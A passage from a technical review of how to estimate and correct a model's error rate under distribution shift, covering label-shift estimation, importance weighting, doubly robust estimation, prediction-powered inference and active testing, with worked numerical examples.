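WATCH was at least three times as fast under the strict guarantee, but under the looser one it was only slightly faster on medical spending and no faster on bike rentals. Part of its speed comes from testing for a broader range of changes. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas counts how often a prediction set misses the true label, while WATCH responds to any change in the scores that its weights do not account for. A concept shift that made the labels easier to predict could also trigger it, so an alarm from WATCH does not prove that performance has fallen.

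### Splitting a rise in errors into mix and behaviour

Once the developer has some labels from deployment, they can work out how much of a rise in errors comes from the change in mix. Suppose the share of hard cases in the running example has risen from 10% to 20%. Suppose also that, contrary to the usual assumption, the error rates within the groups have risen, from 4% to 5% for routine cases and from 30% to 40% for hard ones. The overall error rate is now 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, which is 5.4 percentage points higher than before.

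With the old error rates, the new mix would give 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or 9.2%, so the mix accounts for 2.6 points and the change within groups for 2.8. But the developer could instead start by changing the error rates and keeping the old mix, which gives 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. The change within groups then accounts for 1.9 points and the mix for 3.5. The answers differ because the hard cases, which have become more common, are also the ones on which the model's error rate has risen most.

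Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two error rates on a third mix that contains mainly the cases common in both datasets. For old and new shares p and q, each group's share of this third mix is proportional to pq / (p + q). Here that gives 86.4% routine cases and 13.6% hard ones, and the rise splits into three parts:

| Step | Error rate before and after | Change |
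|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix, at the old error rates | 6.60% to 7.54% | 0.94 points |
| Old to new error rates, on the shared mix | 7.54% to 9.76% | 2.22 points |
| Shared mix to new mix, at the new error rates | 9.76% to 12.00% | 2.24 points |

The mix accounts for about 3.2 of the 5.4 points and the change within groups for 2.2. This split is also a convention, but it has a practical advantage when no groups are recorded. Some inputs may appear in only one dataset, so nobody can compare the model's performance on them before and after. The shared mix leaves out these inputs. To estimate it, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the datasets apart and give more weight to cases whose dataset is hard to predict.

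The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, but 61% accurate in Maryland. Much of the drop came from a change in how the labels relate to the inputs (a concept shift). The researchers had deliberately left out education, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated, so a shift in the mix of education levels looked like a concept shift. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

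Two more models show why it helps to separate the parts that come from the mix. The first model's training data included only people aged 25 or under. Its errors on the general population came mostly from the step between the shared mix and the new one, which suggests that some kinds of people were missing from the training data. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The second model's training data merely overrepresented young people, and the step from the old mix to the shared one was larger. Reweighting the existing data before retraining was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

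The split can also explain why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a model to represent old and new satellite images similarly. The method reduced the accuracy lost to changed inputs, but the link between the model's internal features and the labels became less stable, and overall accuracy on the new images did not improve.

### Finding the groups that decayed

The split is more useful if the developer also knows which groups performance fell in. SHIFT, the subgroup test from *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, looks separately for subgroups harmed by a change in the inputs and subgroups harmed by a change in the labels given the inputs. If it finds one, further tests check whether a change in just a few variables could explain the harm.

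The researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance, trained on data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points on average, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using only those variables, raised its AUC from 69.2% to 74.8%. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one.) Retraining the model for everyone gave 73.0%, though the two results' margins of error overlap. But full retraining made the model worse for some people, which the targeted update was meant to avoid.

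In another study, researchers tested a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital after moving it from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly poorer patients. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. SHIFT ranked the number of emergency department visits as the most likely source of both the change in inputs and the change in labels given the inputs. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently, so reweighting the patients would have treated a data error as a change in the population. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the harm from changed inputs was no longer significant.

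SHIFT's explanations need this kind of follow-up because it lists a set of variables as a possible explanation when a test fails to rule that set out. With little data, the test can fail to rule out almost any set.

### Identifying the type of shift from images alone

The method of Roschewitz and colleagues, described in the previous section, identifies the type of shift without labels from deployment. They resample the held-out data to match the new disease frequency. If the image features still differ, they also compare the model's outputs before and after resampling. If resampling removes a difference in outputs, they conclude that both the disease frequency and the images have changed. Otherwise they attribute the shift to the images alone.

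The method correctly identified 85% of changes in disease frequency with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified 89% of changes in scanner or image source with about 500 images or 250 mammography exams. Combined shifts were harder to identify, and it got 85% of them right with 1,000 images. When disease frequency and the proportion of women both changed, the share it identified correctly ranged from 97% on one chest X-ray dataset to 75% on another.

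These results matter for choosing a correction, because adjusting for disease frequency can make a model's confidence much less reliable if the real cause is a new scanner. But the detection method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, and group weights are appropriate only for a new mix. Hospital records of scanner type, age and sex would help separate the two. The experiments also included only types of shift that the method has a category for. It has no category for concept shift, and will report no shift if the images stay the same.

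### What unlabelled cases cannot show

No test that uses only inputs and model outputs can detect a change that affects only the labels. Suppose a new medical guideline reverses the correct yes-or-no answer for a random tenth of the running example's routine cases. The model's error rate on routine cases rises from 4% to 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 96%, or 13.2%, and its overall error rate rises from 6.6% to 14.9%. The inputs, the model's answers, its stated confidence and the group mix all stay the same, so even a million unlabelled cases would not reveal the change. Retrained models would also disagree no more than before.

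Drawing conclusions about labels from unlabelled cases requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, set out two such assumptions. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs for each label is fixed, so a change in the inputs implies that the label frequencies have changed. To test for concept shift, they assume instead that the overall distribution of inputs is fixed. Any difference from the old data must then lie in the labels given the inputs, and detecting it requires some new labels. Unlabelled cases can only help the test make better use of those labels, through a model fitted to them.

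Unlabelled data usually cannot confirm these assumptions, so a small labelled sample is a useful safeguard. In the guideline example, a single test on about 90 randomly chosen, newly labelled cases would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in errors.

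## Estimating the weights

When both datasets record the group, each group's weight is its share of the target data divided by its share of the test set. In the running example, if half the test set is hard cases, the weights are 1.8 for routine cases and 0.2 for hard ones.

The target shares are often estimates. If a random sample of 200 target cases contains 20 hard ones, the 95% confidence interval for the hard share runs from about 7% to 15%. The hard weight could then be from 0.13 to 0.30, and the corrected error rate from 5.7% to 7.9%. Counting the groups in 2,000 target cases instead of 200 would cut the width of this range by about two thirds, but labelling more test cases would not narrow it.

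### When a classifier assigns the groups

If nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can train a classifier to recognise them, but its mistakes distort the shares. Suppose it flags 80% of hard cases and, by mistake, 10% of routine ones. With a hard share of p, it flags 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) of all cases, or 0.1 + 0.7p. If it flags 45% of the test set, the hard share is (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 50%. If it flags 17% of the target cases, their hard share is 10%. In general,

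true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI-designed drugs, shows that without this correction, the measured difference between the datasets is the true difference multiplied by the denominator. The denominator is 0.7 here, so a true difference of 40 points looks like 28. The correction requires the classifier to have the same error rates in both datasets. It does in a pure composition shift, but it may not if, for example, the target images come from an unfamiliar camera.

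Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies sampling error, so the developer needs about twice as many cases for the same precision. Uncertainty about the classifier's error rates can matter even more. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance is due to the false-alarm rate, which comes from a study with only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

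The correction works badly for very rare groups. If one case in 1,000 belongs to the group, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about ten false alarms for every true member. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, avoids this problem by applying the correction only within a preselected subset where the group's share is about a thousand times higher.

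When the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether points made by different reviewers were similar, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs. To get confidence intervals, they resampled the reviewed papers 10,000 times and drew new error rates each time, so the intervals reflect uncertainty in both the sample of papers and the error rates.

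Correcting the shares does not identify which cases are hard. If the developer treats the flags as the groups, the weights are 0.17 / 0.45 for flagged test cases and 0.83 / 0.55 for the rest. The weighted error rate is then 11.9%, only about halfway from the test set's 17% to the true 6.6%, because the flagged cases include some routine ones and the rest include many hard ones.

The developer can fix this with the same kind of algebra. About 88.9% of the flagged test cases are hard, and the model errs on 27.1% of them. Of the other test cases, 18.2% are hard, and the model errs on 8.7%. These figures give two equations for the two unknown error rates, whose solution is 30% for hard cases and 4% for routine ones. This assumes that, within each true group, the model errs as often on flagged cases as on unflagged ones, which is doubtful if the hard cases the classifier misses are also the mildest.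 It is safer to have people label the groups in the test set, which is usually small, and to use the classifier only on the target data.

### Inverting a confusion matrix

A developer who has true groups for the test set but only flags for the target data can calculate the weights directly, starting from a table of the test set.

| | Hard | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40% | 5% |
| Not flagged | 10% | 45% |

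Weighting multiplies each column by its group's weight. The weighted rows must match the target data, where the classifier flags 17% of cases and leaves 83% unflagged:

0.40 × hard weight + 0.05 × routine weight = 0.17

0.10 × hard weight + 0.45 × routine weight = 0.83

The only solution is a hard weight of 0.2 and a routine weight of 1.8.

Lipton and colleagues use this method to estimate label shift with any number of labels. The table is the model's confusion matrix, and solving the equations amounts to inverting it. The method requires the same conditions as black-box shift detection, and the model can be biased or badly calibrated. Lipton and colleagues later learned that epidemiologists had used a version of the estimator in 1966.

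Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error of the weights. The bound grows with the size of the true weights and, apart from a logarithmic factor, is inversely proportional to the number of cases. It is also inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from being non-invertible. This singular value is zero if the model cannot distinguish two labels. Even for a perfect model, it is only as large as the share of the rarest label, so rare labels make the weights imprecise. They therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each label when the future mix is unknown.

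Sampling error can make a weight negative, in which case they set it to zero. If the matrix is close to non-invertible, they leave all weights at 1. The developer could instead merge the labels that the model confuses, but would then learn only their combined share. They also suggest correcting only after a test has detected a shift, because estimated weights add error when there is no shift.

### Estimating shares by maximum likelihood

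The confusion matrix uses only the model's predicted label, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker instead use the model's full probabilities to find the label shares that make the new inputs most probable.

1. Start with the label shares in the original data.
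2. For each new case, multiply the model's probability for each label by that label's current share divided by its original share. Rescale the results to sum to 1.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all the new cases to get new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

In the running example, the labels are the two groups. A well-calibrated classifier gives flagged cases an 88.9% probability of being hard and other cases 18.2%. On the target data, the estimated hard share starts at 50%, falls to 30%, 20% and 16% in the first three rounds, and eventually reaches the correct 10%.

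Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with other mixes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the likelihood method estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. At a true share of 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. The comparison may understate how well the confusion matrix method works, because they calculated the matrix on the network's training data. A network is more accurate on its training data than on new cases, which makes the correction too small.

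The likelihood method relies on the classifier's probabilities being well calibrated. If the classifier in the running example were overconfident and gave probabilities of 95% and 10% instead of 88.9% and 18.2%, the estimated hard share would be about 15% instead of 10%. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that ordinary temperature scaling does not solve this problem, because it can leave a model's average probability for a label too high or too low. When they added an adjustable constant for each label, the likelihood method generally did better than confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images. They also proved that the likelihood has no local peaks below its maximum, so the repeated steps lead to the best estimate.

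*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the likelihood method's advantage to the finer detail in the model's probabilities. When the likelihood method used only the confusion matrix for calibration, the two methods performed about equally well. The finer detail can reduce the squared error of the weights by a factor of two to ten. The confusion matrix remains useful when a model outputs only labels or when the developer doubts that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

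Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report better results than the likelihood method on handwritten digits and small photographs. They count each case under its most probable label, starting with the most confident cases, and update the shares as they go. This method suits a classifier that is nearly always right. With the classifier in the running example, every flagged target case would count as hard, and the estimated share would stay at 17%.

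### Weights from a classifier that separates the datasets

When there are no natural groups, each input needs its own weight, which is the ratio of its densities in the two datasets. Estimating this ratio directly is usually better than estimating each density and dividing, because density estimates are poor when inputs have many features, and a small error in the denominator can produce a huge weight.

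One way is to use a classifier that separates the two datasets, as in the classifier two-sample test. Suppose the developer pools 4,000 target cases with 1,000 test cases, half of which are hard. The pool then contains 400 hard cases from the target and 500 from the test set, so a good classifier gives a hard input a probability of 400 / 900, or 44%, of being from the target. The odds are 400 to 500, or 0.8. The target sample is four times as large, so dividing by four gives the correct weight of 0.2. In general, if π(x) is the classifier's probability that input x comes from the target,

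weight = (number of held-out cases / number of target cases) × π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

A classifier may memorise which dataset its training cases came from. It would then give the held-out cases it was trained on probabilities, and therefore weights, that are too low. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids this by cross-fitting, in which the developer splits the data into several parts and weights the cases in each part with a classifier trained on the other parts.

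Lipton and colleagues objected in 2018 that weights from logistic regression, a common choice of classifier, weren't guaranteed to be correct. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) gives conditions under which such weights work. Logistic regression gives the right ratio if both datasets come from the same exponential family, for example if both are normally distributed with equal spread. More generally, a classifier whose probabilities are close to the best possible gives usable weights once the developer caps the largest. This guarantee is weak because the number of cases it requires grows with the eighth power of the desired precision, so halving the error could take 256 times as many cases.

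The formula is least stable when the classifier is nearly certain. A probability of 98% corresponds to odds of 49, and 99% to odds of 99, so a one-point error roughly doubles the weight. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) found that weights from a classifier had high variance even with a single input feature.

The problem gets worse with many features, because the classifier can separate the datasets by details that have nothing to do with errors. If the target hospital prints the date on its X-rays, a classifier can recognise all of them. The held-out images then get weights close to zero, even if the patients are the same. It helps to train the classifier on a few relevant features, such as patient age and the diagnostic model's outputs. This is valid if the diagnostic model errs equally often in both datasets on cases with the same values of those features.

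### Kernel mean matching

Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, choose the weights that make the weighted held-out data look most like the target data. Their method, kernel mean matching, minimises the squared distance

‖ average of weight × Φ(x) over held-out cases − average of Φ(x) over target cases ‖²,

where Φ(x) is the list of features that a kernel implicitly uses to compare cases. This is the same distance that the maximum mean discrepancy test measures, except that the held-out cases now have adjustable weights. A held-out case gets a large weight if it resembles many target cases but few other held-out ones. Each weight must lie between zero and a chosen maximum B, and the average must be close to 1.

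Huang and colleagues used the weights to retrain models on deliberately biased samples. The weights improved on unweighted training in all 23 experiments on standard datasets. In 13 of them, they gave the best results, even compared with weights based on the true selection probabilities. These experiments measured the accuracy of retrained models, so they are only indirect evidence that the weights would give accurate error rates.

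Even with the true weights, the weighted held-out average and the target average differ by chance. The bound on this difference is proportional to √(B² / m + 1 / m′), where B is the largest weight, m is the number of held-out cases and m′ is the number of target cases. If B doubles, keeping the bound the same takes four times as many held-out cases. The number of features does not appear in the bound, but it affects B. If 20 independent features have each shifted so that one of their values is 1.5 times as common, an input with all 20 of those values has a true weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

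The results also depend on the kernel's width, which determines how close two cases must be to count as similar. The usual choice is the median distance between cases, but Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, see no strong justification for it. In high dimensions, most pairs of cases can be about equally far apart, so the kernel gives them similar values. The method is also slow because it compares every pair of cases. Lipton and colleagues could not run it on more than about 8,000 cases.

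### Fitting the ratio directly

Kanamori and colleagues instead model the weight as a function of the input, usually a sum of smooth bumps centred on some of the target cases, and fit the height of each bump. Their aim is to minimise the average squared difference between the fitted weight and the true one over the held-out data. The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square removes the need for it. The part that contains only the true weight does not depend on the fit. In the cross term, multiplying the true weight by the held-out distribution gives the target distribution, which the developer can sample. This leaves

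½ × average of (fitted weight)² over held-out cases − average of fitted weight over target cases.

In the running example, with one weight per group, this is ½(0.5r² + 0.5h²) − (0.9r + 0.1h), where r is the routine weight and h the hard one. The minimum is at r = 1.8 and h = 0.2, which match the ratios of the groups' shares. The version called uLSIF penalizes large bump heights and allows negative ones, so it only requires solving a system of linear equations.

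An older method, KLIEP, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution to the reweighted held-out distribution. It does this by maximising the average logarithm of the weight over the target cases while keeping the average weight over the held-out cases at 1. In the example, it also gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2. Both methods can use cross-validation to set the width of the bumps, fitting on part of the data and computing the objective on the rest. Kanamori and colleagues found uLSIF about as accurate as the best existing method and faster to compute.

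Both methods avoid estimating the two densities separately, but they depend on distances between cases. With many features, a held-out case may be far from every bump and get a weight near zero, or the bumps may have to be so wide that all weights are nearly equal. Reducing each input to a few informative features first is therefore as important here as for a classifier.

### Hidden groups

Weighting by group is valid only if the model's error rate within each group has not changed. This may not hold for recorded groups such as age and sex, because the error rate may differ between subsets of a group that nobody recorded. Researchers call this hidden stratification.

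Weighting by the wrong groups can make an estimate worse. Suppose half of a test set comes from city clinics, where 10% of cases are hard, and half from rural clinics, where 30% are. Overall, 20% of the test cases are hard and the error rate is 9.2%. In the target population, 80% of cases are rural, but only 10% of cases at each type of clinic are hard, and the true error rate is 6.6%. Weighting by location gives rural test cases more weight, which raises the hard share to 26% and the estimated error rate to 10.8%, further from the true rate than the unweighted estimate.

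Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for hidden groups in 223,228 chest X-rays. They clustered the images into 15 groups, using features from a general-purpose image model and the predictions of their own model, which detects enlarged hearts. Their model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

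The group with 61% accuracy is risky to use for weighting. The model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone in it, so its accuracy is roughly the share of these patients who had one. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, and this one seems to be defined more by the prediction than by any trait of the patients. If enlarged hearts are rarer in the target population, more of the positive predictions will be false, and the error rate within the group will rise.

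Other results are better evidence of hidden groups. In one group, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, and the patients tended to be men with a high body mass index. Another group, with 76% accuracy, contained many patients with pacemakers, which the dataset's records do not list. The researchers tested the method on images to which they had added two artificial marks, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, that were linked to the disease in the training data. Comparing accuracy between images with and without one mark missed the much larger gaps caused by the other, but the clustering separated all four combinations. This was an easy test because the researchers had made the marks highly influential.

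Bissoto and colleagues' method assigns cases to groups without labels, so a developer could find groups in the held-out data, assign the target cases to them and use the groups' shares in each dataset as weights. They did not try this. When they replaced the general-purpose image model with one trained on biomedical data, the accuracy gaps were similar but the groups were different, with more of them linked to lung disease. The weights would also depend on the choice of model, so it is worth checking whether different groupings give similar corrected error rates. With more groups, the cases within each are more likely to be alike, but there are fewer cases for estimating each share and error rate.

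### Checking overlap and balance

Weights cannot make up for a kind of case that is missing from the held-out data, so the developer should check for overlap with the target data. If groups are recorded, the developer can look for any that appear in the target data but not in the held-out data. Otherwise, the developer can train a classifier to separate the two datasets and inspect the target cases that it is almost certain come from the target data. Missing cases are hard to detect from the weights because they have none. The true weights do average less than 1 over the held-out data when cases are missing (0.95 if 5% of the target population is missing), but kernel mean matching and KLIEP force the average of their estimated weights to be 1 or close to it.

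A gap in overlap limits what the developer can conclude about the overall error rate. If the error rate is 6.6% on the 95% of the population that the test set covers, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6.3% to 11.3%, depending on the error rate on the missing 5%.

The developer should also check the largest weight. In a test set of 1,000 cases, a case with a weight of 50 accounts for 5% of the total weight, so a wrong answer on that case could raise the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size.

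Developers can also check balance, meaning that the weighted held-out data should resemble the target data in every feature they can measure. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the share of flagged test cases falls from 45% to 17%, matching the target. In the example with city and rural clinics, the same classifier would flag 28% of the weighted test set but only 17% of the target cases, so the developer would know that location was the wrong basis for the weights. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check for label shift, which measures the kernel distance between the weighted held-out data and the target data. That distance should be no larger than chance would produce.

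The check is most useful on features that were not used to estimate the weights. Kernel mean matching, for example, is designed to balance the features it uses, so checking those features is less informative. Like any check that doesn't use labels, this one cannot rule out concept shift.

### Clipping large weights

Developers often clip the weights, lowering any weight above a chosen cap to that cap. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards the held-out mix. Suppose the test set in the running example is 10% hard cases and the target population is 50% hard cases. The correct weights are 0.56 for routine cases and 5 for hard ones, and they give the true error rate of 17%. With a cap of 3, hard cases make up only 37.5% of the total weight, and the estimated error rate is 13.8%. The bias is especially dangerous here because the model is unreliable on the cases that lose weight.

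*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) discusses a smoother alternative, the relative density ratio. It replaces each weight w with w / (αw + 1 − α), which cannot exceed 1 / α. With α = 0.1, the limit is 10, but weights well below it shrink too. The hard weight of 5 becomes 3.6, and the estimated error rate is 14.5%.

A developer can see how much clipping matters by trying several caps. In this example, caps of 3, 4 and 5 give error rates of 13.8%, 15.6% and 17%, and higher caps don't change the estimate further. If the estimate keeps changing as the cap rises, it depends on a few heavily weighted cases, and the developer needs more held-out cases like them.

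## Reweighting error rates

Once every test case has a weight, a developer can use the weights to correct the error rate. Let the loss be 1 for a case the model gets wrong and 0 for a case it gets right. The importance-weighted error rate on n test cases is

(1/n) × sum of (weight × loss).

If the weights are right, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible test sets equals the error rate in the target population. Suppose group k has share p_k where the test cases come from, share q_k in the target population, and error rate e_k in both. Its weight is q_k / p_k, so the average of weight × loss is

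sum of p_k × (q_k / p_k) × e_k = sum of q_k × e_k.

The p_k cancel, leaving the target error rate. The same argument works for individual inputs, with densities in place of shares. The argument fails if a group in the target population has no test cases, or if e_k differs between the two populations.

The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. Suppose the developer in the running example draws test cases at random from a source that is half hard, and gets 480 routine cases and 520 hard ones. With weights of 1.8 for routine cases and 0.2 for hard ones, the weights sum to 968, so a model that got everything wrong would have an importance-weighted error rate of 96.8% but a self-normalised rate of 100%. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) explains that the self-normalised form also works when the weights are known only up to a constant factor. This form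 has a small bias because its denominator also varies by chance, but the bias shrinks as the test set grows.

If the groups are recorded, the developer can instead measure the error rate in each group and average these rates using the target shares. Statisticians call this post-stratification:

sum of q_k × (errors in group k / test cases in group k).

In a test set of 500 routine and 500 hard cases, the model makes 20 errors on the routine cases and 150 on the hard ones, for a raw error rate of 17%. With a weight of 1.8 on each routine case and 0.2 on each hard one, the weighted error count is 20 × 1.8 + 150 × 0.2 = 66, which is 6.6% of 1,000. All three forms give this answer because the weights of the 1,000 cases sum to 1,000.

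### Effective sample size

The standard error of the post-stratified estimate is the square root of

sum of q_k² × e_k × (1 − e_k) / n_k,

where n_k is the number of test cases in group k. In the example it is 0.81 percentage points. A representative test set of 1,000 cases would give 0.79 points, so the wrong mix has cost the developer very little precision. This assumes that the target shares are known. If the 10% hard share comes from a sample of 200 target cases, the standard error rises to about 0.98 points.

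A common shortcut is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (500 × 3.24 + 500 × 0.04), or about 610. It equals the real sample size when all weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an extreme example that uses draws from a standard normal distribution to study only values above 5. Of 10 million draws, about three have a weight above zero.

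The effective sample size is only a rough guide. With 610 representative cases, the standard error would be 1.0 points, but the actual standard error is 0.81 points, which is what about 930 such cases would give. The formula underestimates the effective sample size here because it uses only the weights, as if the losses varied equally in every group. Most of the weight is on routine cases, where the model is nearly always right, so the losses vary little.

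The effective sample size can also overstate the precision of a reweighted error rate. If the test set has 900 routine cases and 100 hard ones, but half of the target population is hard, the effective sample size is 360. The reweighted error rate is only as precise as an estimate from about 260 representative cases, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 hard cases.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes Art Owen's version, which multiplies each weight by the size of the outcome. For error rates, this means applying the formula to the errors alone. The 170 errors in the example have an effective number of 61.5, and 1,000 representative cases would contain 66 errors. The ratio is 93%, which agrees with the exact calculation.

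### Oversampling hard cases on purpose

A developer who oversamples hard cases deliberately can calculate the weights from the sampling plan. Suppose a pool of 10,000 target cases contains 1,000 hard ones, and the developer labels 500 cases from each group. A hard case has a 1 in 2 chance of selection and a routine case 1 in 18. Each labelled case gets the inverse of its chance as its weight, so it stands for 2 or 18 cases in the pool. The estimated number of errors in the pool is 150 × 2 + 20 × 18 = 660, or 6.6%. (If selection also depends on whether the model failed, the developer needs separate probabilities for failures and successes.)

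Sampling each group in proportion to its population share times the standard deviation of its losses gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. With 1,000 labels, 206 would go to hard cases, about twice their share of the population.

| Routine cases | Hard cases | Standard error, overall | Standard error, hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0.75 points | 4.6 points |
| 794 | 206 | 0.70 points | 3.2 points |
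| 500 | 500 | 0.81 points | 2.0 points |

An even split is slightly worse than the others for estimating the overall error rate but much better for measuring how the model does on hard cases. A developer who cares about both might choose a split in between.

### Adding a model's guesses

Weighting uses unlabelled target cases only to estimate the weights. A developer can get more out of them by training a second model to guess the deployed model's loss on each case. The average guess over the target cases is already an estimate of the error rate, but it is biased if the guesses are. A doubly robust estimate corrects this bias with the labelled test cases:

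average guess over target cases + average of weight × (loss − guess) over test cases.

The correction averages zero, whatever the weights are, if the guesses are right on average for every kind of input. It also removes any bias in the guesses if the weights are right. Suppose the second model's guesses in the running example are 4% for routine cases but only 20% for hard ones, and a classifier gives weights of 1.7 and 0.3 instead of 1.8 and 0.2. The true error rate is 6.6%.

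| | Weights alone | Guesses alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guesses are wrong | 6.6% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Only the weights are wrong | 7.9% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Both are wrong | 7.9% | 5.6% | 7.1% |

When the weights and the guesses are both wrong, the remaining bias is the product of the two mistakes. The weights overstate the share of hard cases by 5 percentage points and the guesses understate the error rate on hard cases by 10, so the bias is 0.5 points. Two moderately good models can therefore produce a very good estimate, provided the developer fits them on cases not used for the estimate.

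Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, applied this to hospitals, where outcomes are often known only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. They divided the usual weight by the probability that a patient's outcome was recorded. They tested four methods on real patient records with simulated outcomes, so that they knew the true error. The doubly robust estimate was the least biased at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original one. Using both sets of weights without guesses left significant bias. The doubly robust estimate's advantage in total error was less consistent, and at some hospitals a simpler method did about as well. All the methods became biased when they changed the link between inputs and outcomes, or let an unrecorded variable affect both the outcome and whether it was recorded.

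Prediction-powered inference, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues used for monitoring, corrects guesses in a similar way, but in its basic form the labelled cases are a random sample of the target population, so they need no weights. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals whatever model supplies the guesses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable number λ:

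λ × average guess over unlabelled cases + average of (loss − λ × guess) over labelled cases.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ to zero ignores them, and a well-chosen λ gives an estimate at least as precise as the one with λ set to zero.

The gain depends on how strongly the guesses correlate with the losses. With plenty of unlabelled cases and the best λ, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². If the developer labels 100 random target cases, the standard error is 2.5 points. Guesses based only on whether a case is routine or hard have a correlation of 0.31 with the losses, so they reduce the standard error only to about 2.4 points. Halving the original standard error would take a correlation of 0.87, which requires guesses that can identify most of the individual errors.

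The basic method is no longer valid if the labelled cases come from a different mix than the unlabelled ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that the developer must then choose whether the estimate describes the labelled population, the unlabelled one or the two combined. For the unlabelled population, weighting the labelled part gives the doubly robust estimate again.

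### Choosing which cases to label

If the developer has a pool of unlabelled target cases but can label only a few, active testing can help choose them. A "surrogate" model predicts the loss on every case in the pool. The developer draws cases with probability proportional to the predicted loss, then weights them to correct for the uneven sampling. If the predictions were perfect, every weighted loss would be the same and the estimate would have no sampling error. But a case with a low predicted loss gets a very large weight if it is drawn, so the estimate can be far off if the actual loss is high.

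In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied active testing to text-classification tasks with budgets of up to 400 labels, using Llama 2 models, which are now old. Active testing reduced the error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for a model ten times its size.

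However, it did badly in one setting, where the 70-billion-parameter model was the surrogate for its own evaluation on a set of film reviews. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed 136 examples with very high losses, about two thirds of which were mislabelled. Presumably the surrogate had predicted low losses for these examples, so the few that were sampled had large weights as well as large losses.

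Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found a similar weakness on two image datasets, where ordinary active testing was less accurate than random sampling. They suggest that the surrogate predicted the losses poorly, which made the weights erratic. Their method subtracts λ times a second model's guess from each loss before weighting, then adds back λ times the average guess over the pool. The remainder varies less, so bad weights do less damage. With up to 500 labels, the method was more accurate than random sampling on both image datasets for two of the three ways of setting λ, but the third, fixing λ at 1, only matched random sampling on one of them. The method also beat the alternatives on four regression datasets, except sometimes with very few labels.

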